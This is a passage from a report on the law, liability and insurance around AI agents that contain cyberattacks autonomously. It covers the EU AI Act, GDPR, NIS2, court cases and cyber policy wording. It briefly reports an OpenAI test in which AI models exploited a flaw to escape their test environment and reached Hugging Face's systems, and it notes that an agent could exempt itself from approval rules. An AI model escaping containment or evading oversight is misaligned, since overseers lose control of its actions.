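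A vendor would answer that the new paragraph was never meant to bring in security tools, only to limit the previous paragraph, which exempts AI used solely for purposes such as convenience and performance optimisation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) can't settle the matter, because they acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recital 55 can't settle it either, because it isn't an operative provision and the Court doesn't let recitals override articles. A cautious operator would treat the OT-link agent as high-risk. It would have a better case for not doing so if independent protection relays would still prevent physical harm, because the draft guidelines take such backups into account.

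The Commission's examples leave the boundary of the high-risk category unclear even for simpler tools. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions is high-risk, while software that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not. The difference may be how far the operator depends on the output.

Operators can also move a system into the high-risk class by changing its use. Whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider states, so a vendor's office-security agent starts outside that class. If an electricity company then connects the agent to substation controls and gives it a safety role, the company can legally become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. Under the July amendment, the original vendor doesn't have to hand over technical documentation if it had clearly ruled out that kind of use. Utilities therefore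 have a solid reason to keep bought-in agents away from operational technology.

Security software built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed by a separate route. Under the Commission's guidance, AI used for cybersecurity in these products may be in scope, and its degree of influence over hazardous processes is a factor (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026).

### When the high-risk rules start to apply

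EU laws usually enter into force some time before their obligations become enforceable, on what Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls the "application" date. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, the application date is now 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delays to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

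No operator has to comply with Article 14 today. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

Under the transitional rule, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility that installs a high-risk agent in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might never come under Article 14. Leaving the design alone may be hard with language-model agents, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and someone will have to decide when a replacement counts as a significant change.

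For now, the AI Act can slow delegation only if operators act ahead of its 2027 rules. A utility signing a five-year contract this winter will want the vendor to commit to meeting those rules, and the utility may avoid features that could put the system in the high-risk class.

### Whether locking an account engages GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. An AI system that disables a person's account on its own makes a solely automated decision about them, but it is harder to determine whether the effect is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

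Some accounts belong to programs, such as one that runs a nightly backup, and locking those is not a decision about a person. If the system locks a clerk's account for an hour, the clerk loses an hour's work but not pay or employment. That loss is almost certainly too small to trigger a rule requiring human approval of decisions about people.

The closest court comparison is a dispute between Uber and some of its drivers. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that a temporary automatic block after a fraud signal did not significantly affect a driver, because it had no lasting effect. In 2023 the city's Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to decisions that had ended drivers' access to the platform, and it regarded the human involvement as little more than symbolic. It therefore matters how long a lock lasts and whether the person depends on the account to earn a living. By that measure,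 a bank customer who cannot pay rent for a week has a much stronger claim than an employee who waits until morning for a password reset.

Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. A quick click from the analyst with ten seconds to respond would not meet that standard. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. By analogy, a security vendor's risk score could be the decision if the operator always disables the accounts it flags.

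Even when Article 22 applies, the company often doesn't have to wait for human approval. The article permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's recitals mention the security and reliability of a service as one purpose for which the law may authorise such decisions. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision after the lock.

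Article 22 therefore has little effect on containment. The company needs a legal basis for locks that could seriously affect someone, and a quick way for people to get a lock reviewed. Article 22 gives the company little reason to delay a lock at 6:05 p.m., but good reason to have someone review it before the end of the night.

### What the cyber agencies advise

The December 2025 OT principles tell operators to limit active AI control of OT "without a human in the loop", citing safety and latency. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds or alternative sensor readings to give a person points at which to intervene.

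This advice covers AI that runs physical equipment, and it is less strict about defence. In a table of AI uses at each layer of an industrial network, the same agencies list autonomous defence of OT and IT among the systems on the business network, with no approval rule attached. The advice is therefore not meant for an agent that protects office machines from the office side, but it is clearly meant for one that opens a breaker. Cutting the link again falls in between, because it changes the conditions the control room works under without touching the equipment.

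The principles also end with a disclaimer that they are voluntary and impose no requirements. CISA and its partners cannot fine an operator for ignoring them.

The May 2026 Five Eyes paper is stricter. The agencies recommend using agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want a human to approve any high-impact action in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend that the people who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval, because an AI agent making that decision could exempt itself. For moderately risky actions, the paper allows several AI agents to approve one another's proposals, with a person added when the stakes are high.

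Isolating the laptop would count as low-risk. Disabling the administrator's account probably would not, because the agencies classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the impact of disabling the account is hard to predict. Under this advice, that action would need the analyst's approval.

The paper is less suited to this question because it covers the risks of agents in general, with scenarios in which agents approve purchases, answer support tickets and install software updates. It recommends that an uncertain agent stop and escalate to a human. That is sensible when stopping only leaves an invoice unpaid, but if a defence agent stops during a ransomware attack, the ransomware keeps spreading. An operator that follows the advice literally is assuming that the loss from waiting, L in the earlier formula, is close to zero.

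The Australian Signals Directorate's note of 24 July 2026 is more open to defensive use than the May paper, although it was prompted by an OpenAI test in which AI models exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment and then gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The note describes agentic AI as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encourages organisations to keep adopting it. It advises human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and recommends that people be able to review, interrupt and, where necessary, reverse agents' actions. Organisations should start with lower-risk uses and extend autonomy only as their assurance improves. The May paper also recommends increasing autonomy in stages, so the two differ more in emphasis than in substance.

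Neither document specifies how much evidence justifies moving an action from prior approval to supervision afterwards. Operators have to set that threshold themselves, ideally using records of how often their analysts reject the agent's proposals.

### How advice comes to bind

Voluntary advice can still constrain an operator, through several routes that don't need the agencies to enforce anything.

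Some statutes refer to official guidance indirectly. NIS2 requires security measures that take account of the state of the art and, where applicable, relevant European and international standards. Official guidance is an obvious place for an inspector to look for the state of the art. The AI Act goes further with harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Data Protection Report explains that following them will create a presumption of conformity. They remain voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance another way. If the standard on human oversight prescribes approval screens, most vendors will probably build them, though Article 14 doesn't mention them.

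Procurement extends rules to companies the rules don't cover. The European Commission notes that a critical entity can require AI Act compliance in purchase contracts without disclosing that the government has designated it. The Commission also expects some buyers to choose compliant systems for liability or governance reasons even if they are not designated. A clause requiring AI Act compliance would require only that a human be able to intervene. If a buyer instead copies the Five Eyes recommendations into its contract, prior human approval of high-impact actions becomes an enforceable obligation on the vendor.

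Audits can make a company's own policy work like an external rule, because auditors typically check whether the company does what it has written down. If the electricity company's policy is that "no administrator account is disabled without the duty manager's approval", then software that disables one at 6:05 p.m. without asking has breached a control, even if it saved the company. Many approval rules that look external may be company policies, which the company can rewrite.

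In a negligence claim, a court asks what a reasonably careful operator would have done. The agencies' disclaimer doesn't prevent a claimant from using the OT principles as evidence of this, and Crowell & Moring expects lawyers to use the American guidance on isolating OT in the same way. An operator that let ransomware spread while it waited for approval would also have to explain why it hadn't prepared the isolation plan that the same agencies recommend. An operator that departs from the advice for recorded reasons is in a better position than one that never read it.

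### Duties that need a person in command

Notification is part of incident command, and the law assumes human judgement in this task but seldom makes that explicit. Under NIS2, which is implemented through national laws, an operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning must indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could have cross-border effects. The operator must then send a fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification.

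These provisions do not forbid software from drafting the warning, or even sending it. But someone has to judge whether an incident is significant, and the company answers for the content. The directive also involves people earlier by requiring management to approve and oversee the company's security measures, with consequences for managers who fail to do so. This approval covers the measures as a whole, so a board that has approved a policy of automatic laptop isolation does not have to approve each isolation.

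In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered operators to report a major incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These duties bind only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then set a new target of May 2026. The Act lets an outside party, such as a law firm or incident-response company, file the report, but the operator remains responsible for reporting.

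Both laws start the clock based on what the company knows or believes, and it is unclear whether a conclusion reached only by its software counts. Suppose the agent contains an intrusion at 6:05 p.m. and nobody reads its log until 8 a.m. If the agent's conclusion counts as the company's awareness, almost 14 of the 24 hours have already passed. An operator that lets software act alone should therefore have it alert a person immediately, even when it doesn't need approval.

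A wrongful containment can itself trigger the duty to report, because NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on systems and services and doesn't require an attacker. If the agent cuts the OT link because of a false alarm and causes severe disruption, the electricity company may have to report an incident caused by its own defence system.

These notification deadlines run to hours or days, far longer than an attacker needs to spread beyond the first compromised machine, so they give no reason to delay containment. But CIRCIA also requires operators that report an incident to preserve the relevant data, and the Five Eyes agencies advise holding any agent's request to delete logs until a person has approved it. Isolating an infected server keeps the evidence on it, but wiping and rebuilding the server may destroy that evidence, so an operator can reasonably let the agent isolate servers on its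 own and require human approval before it wipes them.

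## Who is liable when containment is wrong or late

Few statutes require an operator to get approval before containing an attack, but fear of liability for a mistake could also lead operators to wait for it. Two hypothetical incidents at the electricity company, one a wrongful containment and the other a late response, show who could take legal action against whom.

One stormy afternoon, the company's defence agent mistakes a supplier's maintenance session for an intruder and cuts the operational technology (OT) link. The control room's switching software can no longer reach its licence server and shuts down. When a tree brings down a line, staff can't reroute power from their desks, and 30,000 customers lose electricity for nine hours.

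In the late lockout, the agent reports at 2 a.m. that someone has stolen the administrator's account and requests permission to disable it. An analyst at the outside firm that monitors the network at night has to phone the company's duty manager for approval, and the manager wakes on the fourth call. During the 40-minute delay, the attackers copy the customer database, encrypt the billing servers and reach a contractor's computers through a shared connection.

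| Who pursues whom | After the wrongful cut | After the late lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and the contractor against the operator | Claims for injury or damaged property, rarely for lost trade | Claims over stolen personal data; the contractor depends mostly on its contract |
| Regulator against the operator | Fine if the cut exposed poor continuity planning | Fine if the delay exposed poor incident handling |
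| Operator against the AI vendor | Contract claim, usually up to a cap | Weak claim, since the agent raised the alert in time |
| Operator against the security firm | Little, unless the firm configured the agent | Contract claim if the firm missed an agreed response time |
| Injured people against the AI vendor | Product liability in the EU | Product liability in the EU, if the attack caused physical harm |
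| Company, shareholders or regulator against directors | Possible if the board neglected oversight | The same |

### Customers who lose power

Without a contract or a special statute, customers would usually sue in negligence. They must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable operator would have done), and that this caused them a foreseeable loss.

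Even a customer who proves carelessness may recover little, because courts in England and many American states restrict claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or damage to the claimant's property. In the best-known English example, *Spartan Steel v Martin*, contractors dug through a cable and cut off a steelmaker's power for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but refused £1,767 for the lost profit on four further melts that the factory couldn't make without power.

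After a wrongful power cut, a café could claim for spoiled food but probably not for lost sales. A patient whose home ventilator stopped would have a much more serious claim.

American utilities are further protected by their regulator-approved terms of service, which commonly limit liability for interruptions to cases of gross negligence, meaning a serious departure from ordinary care. After the 1977 New York blackout, a grocery chain won damages from the utility Consolidated Edison because a jury found gross negligence. In 1985, however, New York's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase in the same blackout. The landlord held the contract for electricity in the shared areas, so the utility owed the tenant no duty there.

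Hospitals are more exposed because English law gives them a duty to protect patients that they can't pass to a supplier. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a health service trust that uses another company's diagnostic AI. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The same reasoning might apply to a security agent that disconnects patient monitors.

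### Claims after a late response

The contractor whose computers the attackers encrypted has a harder case than the ventilator patient, because courts more readily hold people liable for causing harm than for failing to stop someone else from causing it. Unless the contractor's contract with the operator covers security, the operator can argue that the criminals did the damage.

Causation is also harder to prove for the late lockout than for the wrongful cut, where the log records the agent cutting the link and the switching software failing seconds later. A claimant suing over the late lockout must show that disabling the account at 2 a.m. would have kept the attackers out of the contractor's systems, even though they may already have held a second account.

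Poor records can reduce that advantage. According to A&O Shearman, English courts may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep information created the uncertainty. An operator should therefore log why its agent waited as carefully as it logs why the agent acted.

Customers have a better claim when personal data is stolen. The GDPR requires organisations to secure personal data and lets people claim compensation when a violation of its rules harms them. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and that fear of misuse can itself be damage.

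American customers bring class actions instead. MGM Resorts agreed in 2025 to pay $45 million to settle lawsuits over data breaches in 2019 and 2023. The 2023 attack also shut down many of its hotel and casino systems, but the settlement was for the stolen data.

### Reasonable care when software decides

In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how existing English law would handle harm from AI. They wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges and lawyers that published the final version in 2026. The statement doesn't bind courts, though judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

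The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much would depend on the system's limitations and on how closely people supervised it, or should have. An operator would have little room to argue that a mistaken isolation was unforeseeable, because false alarms are a familiar weakness of security software, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

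According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also thinks that failing to check a new AI system before using it is likely to breach a professional's duty, and that failing to oversee its outputs is likely to be negligent. The law firm describes this oversight as putting a "human in the loop". The passage concerns professionals such as lawyers and radiologists, who have time to check an output before a client relies on it, but a cautious in-house lawyer could read it as a reason to require approval for every containment.

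Adding an approver doesn't remove the operator's liability. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who wrongly uses one. If an analyst carelessly approves a containment action, the operator can therefore be liable for the analyst's negligence. If the agent acts alone, claimants have to show fault in how the operator chose, configured or supervised it.

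California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault, so an operator isn't liable for every mistake its agent makes. But neither the operator nor the vendor can use the agent's autonomy as a defence, and the same rule would apply if the agent wrongly dismissed an alert and the attack spread.

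### What the operator can recover from suppliers

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that supply and use AI. Security vendors' contracts usually exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's total liability, often at about a year's fees. If the electricity company pays $300,000 a year for its agent and the wrongful cut costs it $5 million, it would recover 6% of its loss under such a cap.

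The vendor may be in a similar position with the company that supplies its underlying model. A&O Shearman describes application developers as part of a "squeezed middle" who may be unable to pass liability back to the model developer. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found more generally, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

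If its contract required it to get the customer's permission before disabling an account, the security firm that rang the duty manager met its obligation even though the attack spread. If the firm had promised to contain confirmed attacks within 15 minutes, it breached the contract, but a liability cap probably applies there too.

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, is testing in court how far such a provider is responsible. In July 2025 it sued its IT contractor Cognizant for $380 million over a 2023 attack. Clorox alleged that Cognizant's help desk had given the attackers passwords and that its staff had failed to deactivate certain accounts during the clean-up. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow help-desk service. The allegation about accounts resembles the late lockout, because Clorox blames a supplier for containing an attack badly.

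### The CrowdStrike outage

In the largest known failure of a security product, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed more than 8 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024 and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. No system had mistaken something harmless for an attack, but the harm resembled a wrongful containment on a huge scale because the defensive software took its own customers' machines out of service.

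Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million after a CrowdStrike update caused a computer outage. It sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a Georgia state judge let it try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing, sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

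Gross negligence matters because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse it. CrowdStrike's lawyers have said the contract caps its liability in the single-digit millions, which would leave Delta to bear at least 98% of its claimed loss. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* is less favourable to Delta than Reuters is. It reports that the judge dismissed the most serious allegations, including product liability, and that the ruling suggests the cap will apply. It adds that Georgia judges may dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it can't succeed, so the fact that a claim survived is weak evidence of its strength.

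Delta's case was still in progress in January 2026, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). That month a federal judge dismissed a shareholder suit because the investors hadn't shown that CrowdStrike intended to deceive them, though he allowed them to try again. He had dismissed a passengers' suit in June 2025 because a federal law deregulating airlines overrode their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. The passengers appealed. Customers of a bank or power company wouldn't face that obstacle, though many would still face the limits on claims for economic loss.

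The US government investigated Delta, the operator, over the disruption and closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

An operator suing over a wrongful containment would probably have a weaker case than Delta. Delta complains of an update it never agreed to, whereas the electricity company chose to switch on autonomous containment and decided which systems the agent could act on. The vendor would argue that the company gave the agent too much authority or ignored the instructions. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks a claimant's failure to follow warnings, or to intervene when errors first appear, could reduce its damages in English law.

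### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software, including AI, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December. Some may be late, since Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found on 4 December that Ireland hadn't yet published a draft law.

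The directive gives operators almost no way to recover their losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and all data used for professional purposes. Its recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, add that pure economic loss doesn't by itself trigger liability. The electricity company therefore couldn't recover its own losses from the AI vendor under the directive, and the café couldn't claim for its lost takings.

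The ventilator patient could claim compensation, and perhaps so could a household whose freezer thawed. The vendor's liability cap wouldn't apply to these claims, because the directive doesn't let contracts limit what an injured person can recover. If the vendor refused to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, the court would presume the software defective unless the vendor proved otherwise.

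These rules cover failing to act as well as acting wrongly. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider its failure to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as the example. A vendor's liability to the injured person also isn't reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. If an agent missed an attack that then injured someone, the vendor could owe compensation just as it would for a harmful false alarm.

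Waiting for approval could still protect the vendor, because arguably an agent that spotted the attack and asked permission has done its job and the operator is responsible for the delay. A vendor worried about product liability might therefore ship its agent with approval switched on and leave customers to switch it off. This wouldn't be a complete defence, because under the recitals warnings can't make a defective product safe, and a design that makes approval too slow to be useful might itself be a defect.

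Operators can also count as manufacturers, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A utility that builds its own agent could therefore face these claims directly. Agents already in service stay under the older rules, at least until they are changed substantially enough to count as new products. Replacing the underlying language model might be such a change.

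Britain is considering a similar change. Strict liability there generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, but the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to extend it to software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Commission's final recommendations aren't due until late 2027. The EU has no separate liability law for AI, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over whether to revive the idea.

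### Directors and security chiefs

EU countries must make it possible to hold directors liable if they neglect their NIS2 duty to approve and oversee security measures. For the most important operators, each country's maximum fine on the company must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company ignores orders to fix its shortcomings, authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managerial work. NIS2 also covers larger managed security firms, so a regulator could also pursue the firm that made the phone calls.

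The directive doesn't favour waiting over acting. Its required measures include both incident handling, which the late lockout calls into question, and business continuity, which the wrongful cut calls into question. In either case, a board has a reasonable defence if it discussed which actions the agent could take alone and recorded its reasons, but a poor one if it left the vendor's default settings in place without discussing them.

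In the United States, shareholders rarely succeed in holding directors personally liable for a cyberattack. Under Delaware law, which governs many large companies, shareholders generally have to show that directors acted in bad faith, for instance by knowingly ignoring their duty to monitor risks. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed such a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' networks.

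Security chiefs worry about personal liability too, but the two best-known American cases are about disclosure. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after a data breach. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023 over what they had told investors about security. A judge dismissed most of that case in 2024, and the Commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

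Neither man was in court for isolating a machine too early or too late. A security chief has more to fear legally from a misleading report about a containment than from the containment itself, which is another reason to keep accurate logs. Losing the job is probably a larger risk than legal liability, and the law offers little protection against it.

### American protection for defensive measures

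The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing in American law to a general protection for cyber defenders. It authorises a company to operate "defensive measures" on its own systems, or on another organisation's with written consent. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm other people's systems without their consent. Isolating one of the company's own laptops clearly qualifies as a defensive measure.

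The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to operate defensive measures, but the section that bars lawsuits mentions only monitoring systems and sharing or receiving threat information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* distinguishes the Act's liability protections for sharing information from its "authorizations and protections" for monitoring and defensive measures. The authorisation would help a company accused of breaking wiretapping law by blocking traffic, but probably wouldn't defeat a negligence claim over a resulting blackout.

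The Act also states that receiving a warning creates no duty to act on it. This slightly favours an operator that responds slowly, though a court could still find a duty under other law.

The law is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December. It has lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The February renewal applied retroactively to cover the gaps. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035 and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November.

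Another short extension is possible. The White House budget office has asked Congress for stopgap funding until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and earlier stopgaps have also extended the Act. A lapse would matter more for sharing threat information than for containment, since companies don't normally need a special law to disconnect their own machines.

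### Does the law favour waiting?

If an operator pays for all the harm of a wrongful containment but only part of the harm of a late one, it will wait too often. In the earlier example of the administrator's account, delay cost $0.4 million, a wrongful lockout cost $2 million and the reviewer caught 80% of mistakes, so the break-even probability of compromise was 0.80. That threshold would be higher for an operator that paid only part of the cost of delay.

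If the operator bears only half the cost of delay, because the rest falls on customers and contractors who can't recover it, the break-even becomes 1.6/(0.2 + 1.6), or about 0.89.

An alert that is 85% likely to be real falls between the two figures. Acting alone has an expected cost of $0.30 million, which the operator bears in full. Waiting has an expected cost of $0.40 million, of which the operator bears only $0.23 million. The operator therefore waits, which lowers its own expected cost by $0.07 million but raises the total by $0.10 million.

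The result depends entirely on how the law divides each loss.

| Share of losses the operator bears | Break-even for disabling the account |
|---|---|
| All of both | 0.80 |
| Half the cost of delay, all the cost of a mistake | 0.89 |
| Half of both | 0.80 |
| All the cost of delay, half the cost of a mistake | 0.67 |

For the account, the assumption that favours waiting is plausible. A wrongful lockout mostly damages the operator's own business, through a failed backup or stranded repair staff, and the operator recovers little because the vendor's liability is capped. Delay can also harm outsiders such as the contractor, who would have to establish liability for an omission and prove causation. Data protection claims and fines shift some of the cost of delay back to the operator, so half is probably too low an estimate of the operator's share where the attackers are stealing personal data.

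For the OT link, the bias may well run the other way, because most of the harm from a blackout falls on customers who can't claim for it. Suppose a wrongful cut costs $20 million but the operator bears only $5 million of that, while it bears the full $0.4 million cost of delay. The confidence it needs to break even on an unapproved cut then drops from about 98% to 91%. At 95% confidence, the operator would save money by cutting the link without asking, although waiting would cost less overall ($0.58 million against $1 million).

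Few utilities are likely to be careless about causing a blackout, since safety rules, regulators and public anger all discourage it. But the law of damages alone gives the operator too little reason to be careful with the most dangerous action.

A human signature could also reduce what a mistake costs the operator, if courts treat review as evidence of care. Suppose a wrongful lockout costs the operator $2 million when software acted alone but $1 million when a reviewer approved it. That difference raises the break-even probability for acting without review only from 0.80 to 0.82 if the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, but from 0.69 to 0.78 if the reviewer catches 45%. The legal value of a signature therefore distorts the decision more when the reviewer catches fewer mistakes.

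### When waiting is the negligent choice

Liability can also push operators towards automation. Under the taskforce's statement, a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) reports that the test is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used it. Examples of possible negligence are a radiologist who doesn't use an accurate, affordable tool for finding tumours, and an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies when there are too many transactions to check by hand. An analyst facing thousands of alerts is in a similar position to the auditor.

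In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed a weather forecast and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the American judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same logic, an operator that makes every containment wait for approval couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

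In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If the precaution is letting the agent act alone, the burden is the extra wrongful containments, and the harm prevented is the damage that would occur while waiting for approval. The rule for when software should act without asking uses the same comparison. A court that applied Hand's test well would count harm to others as well as to the operator, which would correct much of the bias in the account example.

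This argument is strong for laptops, because software can isolate them at once and an analyst can reconnect them with a click. An operator that let ransomware spread from a laptop while waking someone to approve isolation would struggle to show that the delay was reasonable.

The argument is weaker for the administrator's account. A claimant would have to prove that reasonable operators let software disable such accounts on its own, while the operator could cite the Five Eyes agencies' advice to get human approval for high-impact actions. A&O Shearman also expects liability for not using AI to arise mainly where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome. A court might instead find the operator careless for relying on the phone list, because it could have avoided the delay by giving the night analyst authority to disable the account, without letting software act alone.

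However, a night analyst with that authority costs much more than software that is already installed. An operator that fears liability for delay will therefore be tempted to automate even where better staffing would meet the standard of care. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the taskforce's chair, told the Law Gazette that few AI cases have reached the courts. For now, operators' lawyers therefore have to weigh these risks largely by analogy.

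## What insurers exclude, ask and charge for

An operator that can't recover a loss from its suppliers may still be able to claim on its own insurance. Four kinds of policy are relevant. Cyber insurance pays a company's own costs after a computer incident, such as lost income and rebuilt servers, and some claims that others make against it. General liability insurance pays when the company injures someone or damages their property. Professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, pays when faulty work or advice costs a client money. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for claims against the people who run the company.

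If these policies pay for attacks more readily than for mistaken containment, they give the company a reason to wait for approval.

### One wrongful cut, four policies

In the earlier example, the electricity company's agent mistook a supplier's maintenance session for an intruder and cut the OT link, leaving 30,000 customers without power for nine hours. The four policies divide that loss roughly as follows.

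| Policy | What it might pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The company's lost income and extra costs | No attacker, a waiting period, an exclusion for blackouts |
| General liability | The ventilator patient's injury, thawed freezers | A generative AI exclusion, if the insurer has added one |
| Professional liability (usually the vendor's or security firm's) | The company's claim against its supplier | The company must show that the supplier did something wrong |
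| D&O | A claim that the board neglected to oversee the agent | A blanket AI exclusion in some policies |

Cyber policies pay only after specified events, called triggers. The standard British policy from the insurer Tokio Marine HCC (2026) has two triggers for lost income. A malicious system failure is typically an outage caused by an outsider, for instance through a security breach. An operational system failure is an unplanned outage with an innocent cause, such as an administrative or programming error.

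The supplier had permission to connect, so wrongly cutting it off wasn't malicious. It might count as operational, and one of the causes the form lists, "voluntary shutdown", seems to fit containment well. This is a deliberate shutdown of the company's own systems, based on an executive's reasonable belief that it is necessary to limit the economic impact of a security breach. A shutdown prompted by a false alarm could qualify, since the belief has to be reasonable but arguably doesn't have to be correct.

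The condition depends on an executive's belief, and the form limits "executive" to directors, officers and people in equivalent posts, such as a chief information officer or risk manager. That excludes an AI agent, but it also excludes the night analyst and probably the duty manager, so ordinary human sign-off wouldn't satisfy the condition any better than autonomous action would. The chief information officer could approve in advance the circumstances in which the agent may cut the link, and the company could argue that this approval expressed the executive's belief, but a court might not accept that.

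The company could still argue that the cut was an unplanned outage, because the form's list of causes is open-ended. Other insurers' wording is narrower. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* defines a system failure as an "unintentional and unplanned" interruption. Nobody at the company meant to cut the link that afternoon, but the company had authorised the agent to cut it, so an insurer could call the interruption intentional. A specimen policy from Corvus Insurance covers interruptions only from a privacy breach, a security breach, an administrative error or a power failure, so the company would have to argue that the agent's misjudgement was an administrative error.

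Another limit is the waiting period, the number of hours an interruption must last before cover starts. It is eight hours in Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025), which protects a small English local authority, and ten hours in a 2023–24 policy from BCS Insurance Company that appears in the files of Kentucky's utility regulator. Most wrongful containments would be too short to meet either, because somebody notices the problem and reconnects the machine the same day, whereas recovery from ransomware often takes weeks. Even a policy whose wording covers mistakes will therefore pay for attacks much more often.

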